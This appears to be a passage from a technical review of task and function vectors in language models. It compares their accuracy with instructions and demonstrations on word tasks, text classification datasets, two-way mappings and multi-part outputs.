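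In Nadaf's study, the vectors still help after instruction tuning. Average accuracy with a vector is 21 points higher in the instruction-tuned Llama model than in its base version, 9 points higher in Gemma and 7 in Mistral. In Llama, the gain over the plain prompt also grows, from 25 points to 41. If the instruction-tuned model often replies in full sentences, part of that growth could again come from the form of its answers.

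### Moving a vector to another wording

To test whether a vector depends on the exact wording of the prompts it came from, Nadaf took the vector from each of eight templates and added it to the other seven, which gives 56 combinations per task and model. In the Llama base model, average accuracy for plurals was 89% on other templates and 85% on the original ones. For antonyms, it was 74% on both. Accuracy fell from 89% to 79% for past tenses and from 83% to 66% for translation into Spanish, the largest drop.

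The average loss ranged from two to six points across the six models, excluding tasks on which the vectors had hardly worked. Moving a vector between styles, such as from a question to a code-like expression, worked as well as moving it between two templates of the same style. The vector therefore seems to carry something more general than the prompt's wording.

The choice of source template still matters a lot. In the Llama base model, antonym vectors scored 92% with "Given the word {X}, the antonym is" and 10% with "{X} has the opposite meaning of". Capital-city vectors ranged from 22% to 88%. If a template's vectors worked well on its own prompts, they also tended to work well on other templates' prompts, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.93. A vector that fails on a new wording may therefore have failed on its original wording too, which is worth checking first.

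### Instruction, demonstrations or vector

For simple word tasks in recent instruction-tuned models, Davidson and colleagues found that a carefully chosen instruction matches or beats ten demonstrations and does far better than a function vector made from the same instruction. In Nadaf's experiments, by contrast, vectors come close to five demonstrations or beat them, but the starting prompts are much less effective and the vectors benefited from a search over settings.

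A vector can have a clearer advantage when the model has trouble using the demonstrations in its prompt. In *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024) gave models tasks based on pictures, such as naming the capital of the country whose flag was shown. They gave the demonstrations either as pictures or as text. In the model Idefics2, average accuracy over six tasks was 1% without demonstrations. It rose to 43% with five picture demonstrations in the prompt and 31% with a task vector made from such pictures, so the vector recovered 71% of the gain. Five text demonstrations gave 18% in the prompt but 51% as a vector. With text demonstrations in the prompt, the models often described the picture instead of following the pattern.

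In the same model, a vector from a single written instruction did about as well as one from five text demonstrations, and averaging the two vectors improved on the demonstrations alone by 18%. The main comparison doesn't test putting the instruction in the prompt as text before the picture, so it doesn't show whether the vector works better than the written instruction.

Luo and colleagues compared an instruction with a vector when the prompt already contained a conflicting task. They either put the new instruction in the system prompt (text that sets general rules before the user's message) or replaced the model's state near the end of the prompt with a vector made from that instruction. When both tasks were questions about the picture, the model attempted the new one 9% of the time with the system prompt and 36% with the vector. For creative tasks such as inventing a book title, the rates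 were 6% and 65%. A vector can therefore override a request, but answering the user's question is arguably the correct response when the new task is in the system prompt. The test also scored only whether the model attempted the new task.

None of these studies compares adding demonstrations with adding a vector when the prompt already has a good instruction that also specifies the form of the answer. That experiment would show whether vectors contribute anything once the prompt explains the task well. Vectors might have little accuracy left to recover on the 50 tasks Davidson and colleagues used, since instructions alone already match demonstrations there, but Davidson and colleagues report no accuracy for prompts that contain both instructions and demonstrations.

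The comparison is missing especially for current instruction-tuned models. The studies by Davidson and Nadaf used only language models from 2023 or 2024 with at most nine billion parameters. Li and colleagues couldn't get function vectors to work in Gemma 3, so a comparison in that model would have to use task vectors or a different injection method. It would also need to use the chat format these models are trained on, and to choose the layer and strength on separate examples.

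## Results on text classification

In text classification, the model has to assign one of a few agreed labels to a long input, such as a film review. The same labels recur across queries, so a guess is sometimes right and zero-shot accuracy starts well above zero. The labels are also conventions, so a model can interpret a news report correctly and still label it "Business" when the dataset labels it "Technology". An activation vector could therefore help by making the model answer with a label at all, by correcting a bias toward one label, or by improving how the model interprets the text.

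### Eight datasets and five models

Kwon and colleagues compared several kinds of vector on eight datasets, using five models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Three datasets contain film reviews (MR and SST-2 with two labels, SST-5 with five). The others cover news topics (AGNews), encyclopedia entries (DBPedia), question types (TREC), hate speech (HateSpeech18) and whether a sentence is objective or subjective (Subj).

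The zero-shot prompts contain only the text and short headings, with no instruction or list of labels. Some headings, such as "Sentiment:", hint at the task, but others, such as "Label:", do not. Since only the permitted labels count as answers, random guessing would average 34% across the datasets, while the models average between 58% and 70%. The few-shot prompts contain up to 30 demonstrations, with the same number for each label.

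The table gives average accuracies, with the recovery fraction $R$ in brackets.

| Model | Zero-shot | Function vector | Task vector | State vector | 30 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 60.43 | 61.48 (7%) | 65.84 (35%) | 68.25 (50%) | 75.94 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 59.15 | 60.02 (4%) | 69.40 (43%) | 70.22 (46%) | 82.97 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 63.48 | 66.75 (17%) | 70.75 (38%) | 70.37 (36%) | 82.66 |
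| Qwen-2.5-7B | 58.15 | 58.94 (3%) | 68.86 (40%) | 69.76 (44%) | 84.74 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 69.70 | 71.28 (10%) | 75.51 (36%) | 76.01 (39%) | 85.84 |

The task vector closes 35% to 43% of the gap, less than half of what it closes on single words in LLaMA 13B.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning State Vector with Inner and Momentum Optimization*, build a state vector by recording the attention output at the last separator token (such as the arrow) in each of the first $L$ layers. In a run without demonstrations, they replace the attention outputs in those layers with the recorded ones. Without averaging, this is equivalent to using a task vector, because the same separator with the same attention outputs ends up in the same state at layer $L$. They then average over the separators of all the demonstrations, which reduces the influence of any one query. On six single-word tasks,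 averaging improved the results by 10.2% in LLaMA-2-7B and 5.9% in GPT-J. It helps less on classification, where the state vector beats the task vector by at most 2.4 points.

The function vector may have performed poorly partly because Kwon and colleagues used ten heads in every model, fewer than Todd and colleagues used in Llama 2 models of the same sizes.

The averages also hide large differences between datasets. These are the results for LLaMA-3.1-8B:

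| Dataset | Labels | Zero-shot | Task vector | 30 demonstrations | $R$, task vector | $R$, function vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 5 | 49.4 | 66.5 | 79.1 | 58% | 66% |
| AGNews | 4 | 75.0 | 81.4 | 87.2 | 52% | 10% |
| HateSpeech18 | 2 | 60.6 | 67.6 | 74.3 | 51% | 17% |
| DBPedia | 14 | 69.0 | 83.2 | 97.7 | 50% | 2% |
| SST-5 | 5 | 25.6 | 34.8 | 48.3 | 40% | 3% |
| SST-2 | 2 | 86.8 | 87.9 | 94.2 | 15% | 7% |
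| MR | 2 | 82.2 | 83.5 | 94.5 | 10% | 8% |
| Subj | 2 | 59.2 | 61.1 | 86.0 | 7% | 1% |

The function vector gains almost 20 points on TREC and an average of less than one point on the other datasets, so its 17% overall comes mostly from TREC.

The order of the datasets changes from model to model. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the task vector raises accuracy on SST-2 from 54.8% to 93.8%, which closes 98% of the gap to few-shot accuracy. On SST-5, which has finer sentiment labels for similar reviews, it closes 12%. Subj is the most consistently difficult dataset. Demonstrations bring four of the five models to between 82% and 93% on it, but the task vector closes at most 36% of the gap in those four, and none of it in LLaMA-2-13B.

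Extra demonstrations improve few-shot prompting more than they improve the task vector. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, going from 10 to 50 demonstrations raises few-shot accuracy from 81.8% to 85.0%, while the task vector's accuracy falls from 70.0% to 69.4%. The task vector's $R$ therefore drops from 35% to 27%.

### A matrix fitted to the effect of demonstrations

Kwon and colleagues propose a method of their own, the linear task vector. It predicts how the demonstrations would have changed the model's final state for each particular query:

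1. Take 256 queries $x_j$ from the training set, without their labels.
2. Run the model on each query alone and again with the demonstrations in front of it. Record the last token's state after the final layer, $\mathbf{h}_{\text{zs}}(x_j)$ and $\mathbf{h}_{\text{icl}}(x_j)$.
3. Fit a matrix $\mathbf{W}$ that predicts the change from the zero-shot state:
$$\mathbf{W}^{*} = \arg\min_{\mathbf{W}} \sum_{j} \lVert \mathbf{h}_{\text{icl}}(x_j) - \mathbf{h}_{\text{zs}}(x_j) - \mathbf{W}\mathbf{h}_{\text{zs}}(x_j) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{W} \rVert_F^2$$
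4. Run the model on a new query $x$ alone, add $\mathbf{v}(x) = \mathbf{W}^{*}\mathbf{h}_{\text{zs}}(x)$ to its final state, and read off the most probable label.

The $\lambda$ term is needed to keep the entries of $\mathbf{W}$ small because 256 queries are far too few to determine them all. The problem has an exact solution, so step 3 needs no gradient descent.

The linear task vector reaches 75.46% accuracy in LLaMA-3.1-8B, closing 62% of the gap, and 79.46% in LLaMA-2-13B, closing 85%. Among vector methods run without gradient descent, it has the highest average accuracy in all five models. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, a query takes 0.023 seconds with the vector, about the same as zero-shot, and 0.224 seconds with demonstrations in the prompt.

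The extra queries explain only part of its lead. The state vector, the best of the other methods, reached only 72.55% in LLaMA-3.1-8B even when given the same 256 queries and their labels. But imitating the few-shot state doesn't always improve accuracy. In Qwen-3-8B, the linear task vector lowered accuracy on MR from 92.4% to 86.7%, even though demonstrations raised it slightly.

To test whether the vector has to depend on the query, Kwon and colleagues replaced $\mathbf{W}\mathbf{h}_{\text{zs}}(x)$ with a constant $\mathbf{m}$, the average change over the 256 queries. With this constant, LLaMA-3.1-8B's accuracy was 55.72%, almost eight points below zero-shot. In the same experiment, accuracy was 75.21% with the matrix $\mathbf{W}$ and 77.74% with a small neural network in its place.

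The constant vector does badly because no layers remain after the injection. If $\mathbf{e}_y$ is the row of the model's final matrix that scores label $y$, then

$$\mathbf{e}_y^{\top}(\mathbf{h}_{\text{zs}}(x) + \mathbf{m}) = \mathbf{e}_y^{\top}\mathbf{h}_{\text{zs}}(x) + \mathbf{e}_y^{\top}\mathbf{m}$$

Each label's score gets the same bonus on every query. This can make the model say "positive" more often, but it can't help the model tell one review from another. The bonus can also be too large. Suppose the score for "positive" minus the score for "negative" is spread evenly from −1 to 1 zero-shot, and from −4 to 8 with demonstrations. The average change is 2, and adding it to the zero-shot scores makes the model label every review positive.

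Kwon and colleagues conclude that a vector must depend on the query. Their experiment supports this only for injection at the final layer. An ordinary task vector is also the same for every query, yet it raises accuracy because the layers after the injection point can combine it with the text.

It is debatable whether the matrix still counts as a task vector. In LLaMA-3.1-8B it has about 16.8 million entries, compared with 4,096 for a single vector. Its solution can also take the form

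$$\mathbf{v}(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{256} \alpha_j(x)\,\bigl(\mathbf{h}_{\text{icl}}(x_j) - \mathbf{h}_{\text{zs}}(x_j)\bigr)$$

where the weights $\alpha_j(x)$ depend on how the new query's state relates to the 256 recorded ones. In other words, the method looks up what demonstrations did to other queries and blends the results.

Like a task vector, this method replaces the demonstrations with something added to the activations. But the addition isn't a fixed vector, and the method resembles distillation, in which researchers train one model to imitate another's outputs. Kwon and colleagues fit a version that makes a 7B model imitate a 72B model. The high scores are therefore good evidence that the zero-shot final state holds much of what the model needs to classify the text, but poor evidence that one vector can encode the task.

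### When the injection strengths are fitted

Kwon and colleagues also report weak results for a method that had previously come close to few-shot accuracy. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit In-Context Learning*, run each demonstration through the model separately. At its last token, they record the output of the attention heads together and the output of the small network that follows them, in every layer. They average these outputs over the demonstrations. Then, at every token of a new query, they replace each module's output $\mathbf{a}$ with a mixture of $\mathbf{a}$ and the average $\bar{\mathbf{a}}$:

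$$\mathbf{a} \leftarrow \lambda\,\bar{\mathbf{a}} + \beta\,\mathbf{a}$$

Each module in each layer has its own $\lambda$ and $\beta$, so LLaMA-2-7B has 128 of these strengths. Each $\lambda$ starts at 0.1 and each $\beta$ at 1, and gradient descent adjusts them to make the demonstrations' correct labels more probable.

On nine datasets, LLaMA-2-7B's accuracy averaged 58.13% zero-shot, 75.12% with this method and 76.37% with demonstrations, usually five per label. The method therefore closed 93% of the gap between zero-shot and few-shot accuracy ($R$). Subj inflates this figure, because on that dataset the model scored 73.8% with the method but only 52.6% with demonstrations. Without Subj, $R$ is 80%. A task vector closed 44% of the gap on the nine datasets, which is close to the results of Kwon and colleagues.

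The two papers differ mainly in how they set the strengths. Kwon and colleagues wanted to compare methods without gradient descent, so their main experiment keeps the starting values of 0.1 for every $\lambda$ and 1 for every $\beta$. This makes the experiment a poor test of the full method. They also reran it with fitted strengths, and the next table shows both versions on the eight datasets, with $R$ in brackets.

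| Model | Starting strengths | Fitted strengths | Linear task vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 62.6 (14%) | 77.2 (108%) | 71.2 (69%) |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 60.4 (5%) | 80.3 (89%) | 79.5 (85%) |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 66.4 (15%) | 71.8 (44%) | 75.5 (62%) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 62.9 (18%) | 68.8 (40%) | 77.6 (73%) |
| Qwen-3-8B | 70.8 (7%) | 74.0 (27%) | 79.6 (61%) |

(The averages for fitted strengths come from the individual datasets. Kwon and colleagues print 72.10 for Qwen-3-8B and 80.46 for LLaMA-2-13B, which don't match their own columns.)

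With fitted strengths, the rerun confirms the original result for LLaMA-2-7B, but findings for newer models disagree. Li, Xu and colleagues found that their method matched demonstrations in LLaMA-3-8B, with both at 72.2% accuracy. (They reported about 81% for both because they divided the sum of nine datasets' accuracies by eight.) Kwon and colleagues found that the same method closed only 44% of the gap in LLaMA-3.1-8B.

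Most of this difference comes from few-shot accuracy. On the eight datasets that both papers use, the fitted method scores 74.6% in LLaMA-3-8B and 71.8% in LLaMA-3.1-8B, while demonstrations give 74.7% and 82.7%. Few-shot accuracy differs most on Subj (62.5% and 86.0%) and DBPedia (82.3% and 97.7%). Kwon and colleagues put 15 demonstrations per label in the prompt for Subj and two for DBPedia, while the other paper used five and one. The model versions also differ, but the other paper's smaller number of demonstrations probably made few-shot accuracy easier to match.

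The fitting step also supplies information that the vectors lack. When Li, Xu and colleagues paired the demonstrations with random labels before extracting the vectors, accuracy in LLaMA-2-7B hardly changed, at 74.37%. When they used random labels to fit the strengths, it fell to 46.85%, well below zero-shot. So the method learns which labels go with which texts mostly by fitting the 128 strengths. The vectors still matter, since accuracy was only 34.61% when they were replaced with noise.

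Injecting at every token also helps. With injection at the last token only, the fitted method got 66.75%, about the same as a task vector. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains small added matrices, got 73.15% after training on the same demonstrations. Because the fitted method uses the demonstrations as training data, a result near few-shot accuracy is less surprising than it would be for a vector that researchers only extract.

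### Label words, label frequencies and the text

When any word in the vocabulary can be the answer, much of the gap between zero-shot and few-shot accuracy comes from whether the model outputs the label words. Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*, scored Llama 2 70B this way on six datasets. Eight demonstrations raised its accuracy from close to zero to roughly 80%. Yet a simple classifier trained on the zero-shot hidden states could tell the classes apart almost as well as one trained on the few-shot hidden states.

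The model chooses between labels $A$ and $B$ by comparing $\mathbf{e}_A^{\top}\mathbf{h}$ with $\mathbf{e}_B^{\top}\mathbf{h}$, so only the part of the state along $\mathbf{e}_A - \mathbf{e}_B$ affects the choice. Zero-shot states already separate the classes, but along other directions, and demonstrations align this separation with the labels. This would explain why a matrix works at the final layer when a constant vector fails, since a matrix can turn one direction into another, while a constant vector moves every state by the same amount.

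Classification accuracy depends largely on induction heads. Disabling the top 10% of them reduced accuracy from 80.6% to 2.5%, but the classes stayed almost as easy to separate.

Yang, Cho and Inoue tested the use of label words more directly, by measuring the share of answers that belong to the label set. In Llama 3 8B, disabling the 3% of heads that most promote the labels as a group cut this share from nearly 100% to about 20%. Disabling the heads that favour the correct label lowered accuracy by about 30% but the share by only about 10%. A vector made from the label-promoting heads raised zero-shot accuracy to roughly the few-shot level, while a vector made from the correct-label heads helped much less.

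These results may explain why the function vector scored low in the comparison by Kwon and colleagues. If the vector mostly makes the labels more likely as a group, it doesn't improve accuracy when answers are restricted to those labels. Nobody has tested this by scoring the same runs with and without this restriction.

A model can still be biased toward one label when its answers are restricted to the permitted labels. Qwen-2.5-7B gets 54.8% on SST-2 zero-shot, close to the roughly 50% it would get by giving every review the same label. It can probably distinguish good reviews from bad ones better than this score suggests, but it may give one label far too often until the task vector corrects this bias.

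The breakdown by Long and colleagues also attributes little of the few-shot gain to better judgement of the text (discrimination). On AGNews and TREC, the label set contributed more to the gain than wording and discrimination combined. But those prompts included an instruction. Without one, a heading such as "Label:" doesn't specify what to judge, so some of the gap in the other studies may come from an unclear task.

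Using vectors from one dataset on another gave mixed results. Li, Xu and colleagues transferred both the vectors and their fitted strengths. Those from SST-2 raised accuracy on HateSpeech18 by 12.0 points, compared with 15.1 for HateSpeech18's own. Supplying the right label words can't explain this gain, because SST-2's labels are "negative" and "positive" while HateSpeech18's are "neutral" and "hate". The vectors might encode hostile tone, or they might just correct a preference for one label. But on TREC and AGNews, vectors from every other dataset lowered accuracy.

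Li, Xu and colleagues had LLaMA-2-7B label random strings "A", strings of special characters "B" and random numbers "C". Its accuracy was 32.6% zero-shot, 66.2% with demonstrations and 86.5% with the fitted method. A change in how often the model gives each label is unlikely to explain these gains, because the model has to match each letter to a kind of input.

On the ordinary datasets, a simple control would be to add an offset $b_y$ to each label's zero-shot score, without any vector:

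$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \left[\, \mathbf{e}_y^{\top}\mathbf{h}_{\text{zs}}(x) + b_y \right]$$

Researchers could fit an offset for each label on the 32 labelled examples already used to choose a task vector's layer. If these offsets raised accuracy as much as the task vector, there would be no reason to think that the vector does more than change the label frequencies. Kwon and colleagues' constant vector also adds an offset to each label, but it uses the average effect of demonstrations instead of the offsets that give the best accuracy, so its failure doesn't rule out that the task vector only changes the label frequencies.

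One test for tasks with two labels needs no fitting. It measures how often a random positive review has a higher score for "positive" minus "negative" than a random negative review. An offset shifts both differences equally, so it can't change this rate. A vector that raises the rate must be changing how the model ranks the reviews. Neither Kwon and colleagues nor Li, Xu and colleagues report either test.

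## Tasks on which one vector fails

Activation vectors recover very little accuracy on some tasks that the model does well with demonstrations. This may be because no single fixed vector can make the model perform the task, or because the extraction method missed a better one. A low score alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Two-step tasks on lists

Todd and colleagues tested eight tasks that require the model to select an item from a list and transform it. For example, given "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", the model has to name the capital of the last country. For these tasks, they counted all queries, including those the model gets wrong with ten demonstrations.

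They made two vectors for each task. They extracted one from demonstrations in the usual way, and composed the other from the vectors of simpler tasks:

$$v^{*}_{\text{last, capital}} = v_{\text{last, copy}} + v_{\text{first, capital}} - v_{\text{first, copy}}$$

Here "first, copy" is the task of repeating the first item. The sum makes sense if each vector consists of a part $\mathbf{s}$ for choosing the item and a part $\mathbf{t}$ for changing it:

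$$(\mathbf{s}_{\text{last}} + \mathbf{t}_{\text{copy}}) + (\mathbf{s}_{\text{first}} + \mathbf{t}_{\text{capital}}) - (\mathbf{s}_{\text{first}} + \mathbf{t}_{\text{copy}}) = \mathbf{s}_{\text{last}} + \mathbf{t}_{\text{capital}}$$

If the two parts depend on each other, the terms don't cancel and the composed vector will be worse. Of the eight tasks, the table shows the six that build on the main single-word tasks in the same paper.

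| Change to the last item | GPT-J, demonstrations | GPT-J, extracted | GPT-J, composed | Llama 2 70B, demonstrations | Llama 2 70B, extracted | Llama 2 70B, composed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% | 98% | 93% | 94% |
| Plural | 90% | 28% | 29% | 98% | 69% | 69% |
| Capitalise | 91% | 64% | 76% | 99% | 93% | 95% |
| Capital city | 32% | 15% | 60% | 81% | 91% | 94% |
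| English to French | 45% | 16% | 6% | 84% | 13% | 17% |
| Antonym | 25% | 2% | 7% | 67% | 43% | 47% |

When GPT-J has to give the past tense of the last verb in a list, its accuracy drops from 89% with demonstrations to 18% with the extracted function vector, which is 20% of few-shot accuracy. The function vector for single verbs recovers a similar share, 19.7% of the verbs that GPT-J gets right with demonstrations, so choosing the last item causes no further loss. For capitalising, the share is about 70% with both single words and lists. The list does seem to matter for antonyms, where the share falls from 48% to 8%, and for capital cities, where it falls from 83% to 47%. These comparisons are rough because the single-word tests include only queries that the model gets right with demonstrations.

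In Llama 2 70B, the extracted vector gets 93% on giving the past tense of the last verb in a list, so one vector can encode a two-step task, at least in a larger model. Translation into French is the exception, with 13% for the vector and 84% for demonstrations. The function vector for translating single words into French also scores low in this model, so the list is probably not the main cause of the low score.

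Composing works best on capital cities in GPT-J, where it gets 60%, compared with 32% for ten demonstrations. GPT-J can therefore find the last country and name its capital in at least 60% of lists, more than the demonstrations show. Demonstrations of the combined task may give the model a weak representation of it, while the simpler tasks provide clearer parts. Llama 2 13B fits this explanation, because demonstrations work well there, at 86%, and composing lowers the vector's accuracy from 73% to 37%. French in GPT-J doesn't fit, because demonstrations work poorly there and the composed vector still does worse than the extracted one.

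Averaged over all eight tasks, composing vectors raises accuracy from 31% to 43% in GPT-J and from 62% to 65% in Llama 2 70B, but lowers it from 49% to 45% in Llama 2 13B. Composing can help when an extracted vector fails, but it does not reliably improve accuracy.

### Mappings that run both ways

In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) propose a theoretical limit on what a task vector can express. They suggest that an injected task vector acts like a single demonstration, formed as a weighted sum of the real ones. They derive this in small transformers with linear attention, a simplified form that is easier to analyse. The derivation goes roughly as follows:

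1. Train the transformer on prompts of pairs $(\mathbf{x}_i, \mathbf{y}_i)$ separated by arrows, where $\mathbf{y}_i = \mathbf{W}\mathbf{x}_i$ and each prompt has a new matrix $\mathbf{W}$.
2. Look for points where the training loss is flat. At some of these, the first layer joins each $\mathbf{x}_i$ to its $\mathbf{y}_i$, and also stores a weighted sum of all the pairs at each arrow. Up to scale, the sum is $\bar{\mathbf{x}} = \sum_i \beta_i \mathbf{x}_i$ and $\bar{\mathbf{y}} = \sum_i \beta_i \mathbf{y}_i$.
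3. The later layers use the pairs as data for estimating $\mathbf{W}$. In the simplest case, the estimate is proportional to $\sum_i \mathbf{y}_i\mathbf{x}_i^{\top}$.
4. Inject the arrow's state into a prompt without demonstrations. The only pair is now $(\bar{\mathbf{x}}, \bar{\mathbf{y}})$, so the estimate is proportional to $\bar{\mathbf{y}}\bar{\mathbf{x}}^{\top}$.

A matrix of this form has rank one, so every output is a multiple of the same vector $\bar{\mathbf{y}}$. This is a severe restriction for a task that runs both ways, such as changing "a" to "A" and "A" to "a". If the matrix turns $\mathbf{x}$ into $\mathbf{y}$ and $\mathbf{y}$ into $\mathbf{x}$, both must be multiples of $\bar{\mathbf{y}}$, so $\mathbf{y} = c\,\mathbf{x}$ for some number $c$. Applying the matrix twice gives back $\mathbf{x}$, so $c^2 = 1$. Then either $\mathbf{y} = \mathbf{x}$, which is copying, or $\mathbf{y}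 = -\mathbf{x}$.

For a small example, let "a" be $(1, 0)$ and "A" be $(0, 1)$. With the two demonstrations a → A and A → a kept separate, the estimate is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

which swaps the two letters correctly. Averaging the demonstrations first gives $\bar{\mathbf{x}} = \bar{\mathbf{y}} = (\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, and the estimate becomes

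$$\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12\\\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}\tfrac14&\tfrac14\\\tfrac14&\tfrac14\end{pmatrix}$$

Now the query "a" produces $(\tfrac14, \tfrac14)$, an equal score for "a" and "A". The average still contains the letter but not the case.

Dong and colleagues tested the prediction on Llama 7B with ten demonstrations. Each two-way task mixes a mapping with its reverse, and the input determines which one applies.

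| Pair | Vector, each direction alone | Vector, both mixed | Demonstrations, both mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower and upper case | 91%, 99% | 55% | 100% |
| English and French | 84%, 70% | 35% | 54% |
| English and Italian | 78%, 74% | 47% | 70% |
| English and Spanish | 88%, 75% | 43% | 64% |
| Go and going | 95%, 97% | 41% | 80% |
| Go and went | 91%, 96% | 33% | 52% |
| Go and gone | 82%, 65% | 33% | 55% |
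| Singular and plural | 78%, 89% | 51% | 76% |
| Antonyms | – | 73% | 83% |
| Copying a letter | – | 98% | 100% |

Over the first eight pairs, the vector averages 85% on a single direction and 42% on the mixture. A drop of about half is what we would expect if the vector made the model apply the same direction to every query, or pick a direction at random. On upper and lower case, the model often produced the right letter in the wrong case when given the vector. Accuracy with demonstrations also falls on mixtures, but only from 92% to 69%.

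The theory's prediction succeeded, but the theory can't be literally true of Llama. If every output were a multiple of $\bar{\mathbf{y}}$, the model could give at most two top answers across all queries, one for positive multiples and one for negative. It then couldn't convert the 26 letters to upper case, which Llama does with 91% accuracy. The later layers of a real model must therefore contribute much more than the linear estimate accounts for, most likely a mapping they learned in training.

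That suggests a simpler explanation for the table. Demonstrations of a two-way task show two rules, and the vector blends them without indicating which one applies to the query. The model can attend to the examples that resemble the query, such as the other lower-case letters, only when the demonstrations are in the prompt.

Antonym pairs also work in both directions, but "give the opposite" is the same rule in each. Dong and colleagues explain the success on antonyms as the case $\mathbf{y} = -\mathbf{x}$. This would require opposites to have roughly opposite vectors, which is doubtful because words like "hot" and "cold" appear in similar contexts. Cyclic tasks also fit the single-rule explanation better. Todd and colleagues found that with a function vector for the next item in a sequence, GPT-J turns "Sunday" into "Monday", "December" into "January" and "z" into "a". The days of the week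 are both inputs and outputs here, but the task is neither copying nor changing a sign.

Other evidence also supports the idea that a task vector combines demonstrations. In Llama, the final arrow draws on all the example outputs just before the layer where injection works best, and later demonstrations affect the vector more, as the theory predicts. The near-linear sums that Wang and colleagues found in function vectors are also consistent with this idea. This evidence does not show that the later layers treat the vector as a demonstration. In the linear transformers, an injected vector did about as well as one demonstration, but Dong and colleagues ran that test only on rank-one matrices, which a single demonstration can represent.

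Their proposed repair is to inject several vectors. For a prompt with $N$ demonstrations, they make $N+1$ task vectors from separate ten-demonstration prompts and overwrite the state at every arrow. These are the results for two-way tasks in Llama 13B:

| Demonstrations in the prompt | No vector | Vector at the last arrow | Vectors at every arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3% | 50.7% | – |
| 1 | 44.8% | 60.4% | 61.8% |
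| 2 | 56.5% | 62.4% | 64.5% |
| 4 | 67.2% | 70.4% | 72.5% |

The extra vectors add one or two points, and less than one point in Pythia 12B. Dong and colleagues suggest that the last arrow matters most because it is the only one that can attend to the whole prompt. The repair also loses much of the practical benefit of a task vector, because it puts demonstrations back into the prompt.

### Longer and more varied outputs

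Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2025), in *One Task Vector is not Enough*, tested task vectors on 3,096 tasks, including rewriting sentences, classifying topics and generating text. They started from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions with example answers, and had two Qwen models write at least 30 input-output pairs for each suitable instruction. They gave Llama 3 8B seven demonstrations per task and repeated this ten times with different demonstrations. Another language model scored each answer out of ten for format and out of ten for correctness.

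In a layer search on 1,000 of the tasks, correctness peaked at layer 15 of 32, but still averaged below three points out of ten. Tikhonov and colleagues grouped the tasks by the first verb of the instruction. Correctness rose clearly at layer 15 for instructions that began with "convert", "classify" or "analyze", but hardly varied between layers for "edit" and "describe". Injection at the earliest layers changes almost nothing, so this lack of variation suggests that the vector did little for "edit" and "describe" tasks at any layer.

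Results also varied within these groups. The vector worked for translating a sentence into French, putting a sentence in the imperative and labelling a topic as sports, but failed for categorising the items in "Banana, Pen, Shark". With demonstrations, the model labelled the banana a fruit and the shark an animal, but with the vector it repeated the list in different orders. The model with the vector also repeated the sentence when the task was to label each word's part of speech.

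Format scores were consistently higher than correctness scores. Under the grader's instructions, any classification label earned full marks for format, even a wrong one, so the vector seems to convey the kind of answer more often than the right answer. These results come from one model, and the grader may be biased.

Tikhonov and colleagues suspected that a complex task uses several vectors, one for each part of the answer. To test this, they had the model turn car descriptions into records with three fields, always in the order colour, city and model. In one condition, they injected an ordinary task vector at the arrow before the answer. In another, they overwrote the state just before each field name or value with the state from the same place in the last demonstration. The table gives the average probability of the correct next token over 100 test cases.

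| Next token | No vector | Task vector at the arrow | Separate vector at each position |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "color" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| The car's colour | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| The word "city" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| The car's city | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| The word "model" | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| The car's model | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

The results for the field names are weak evidence because the names are the same in every record. A state taken just before "city" in a demonstration may already contain the word "city". The values are a better test because they differ between cars. In one example, a state taken just before "green" in the demonstration led the model to write "red", the colour of the new car. That state must have carried something like "give the colour" rather than the word "green".

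Li and colleagues also found that only the states at certain tokens make the model do a task when injected, even though the task can be identified from the states at other tokens too. Their prompts put "Q:" before each input and "A:" before each output, and a task vector normally comes from the colon after the last "A". They also took states from the other formatting tokens and injected each at the matching token of a prompt without demonstrations. In Gemma 3, this gave accuracy close to zero on most tasks. But a simple classifier could identify the task almost perfectly from the state at any of these tokens, and it still did well on a set of list tasks that shared the same vocabulary.

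A vector can also stop affecting the output before the answer is complete. On some tasks that repeat one operation or rearrange a list, a single injection at the colon was enough for the models to produce the whole answer. When a task combined different operations, the models could generally do only the first. One such task requires an antonym, a capital city and a French translation, so the correct answer to "upper, Greece, artists" is "lower, Athens, artistes".

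To recover the later parts, Li and colleagues overwrote the states at the commas between answers. States taken from the matching commas in prompts with eight demonstrations gave 30–46% accuracy on the next answer in Gemma 3 and 20–29% in Qwen3. Injecting the colon's state at the commas instead gave less than 0.5%. With either kind of state, accuracy on answers after the next one stayed below 2%. The states from matching commas gave lower accuracy than task vectors do on a single task, so Li and colleagues suspect that some of the information remains at the colon.

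A mixed task can therefore fail with one vector even though each part has a usable vector of its own. Injecting a single vector at every token might still work. Todd and colleagues used that method to get whole French sentences from GPT-J, but translation, unlike a mixed task, applies the same operation throughout.

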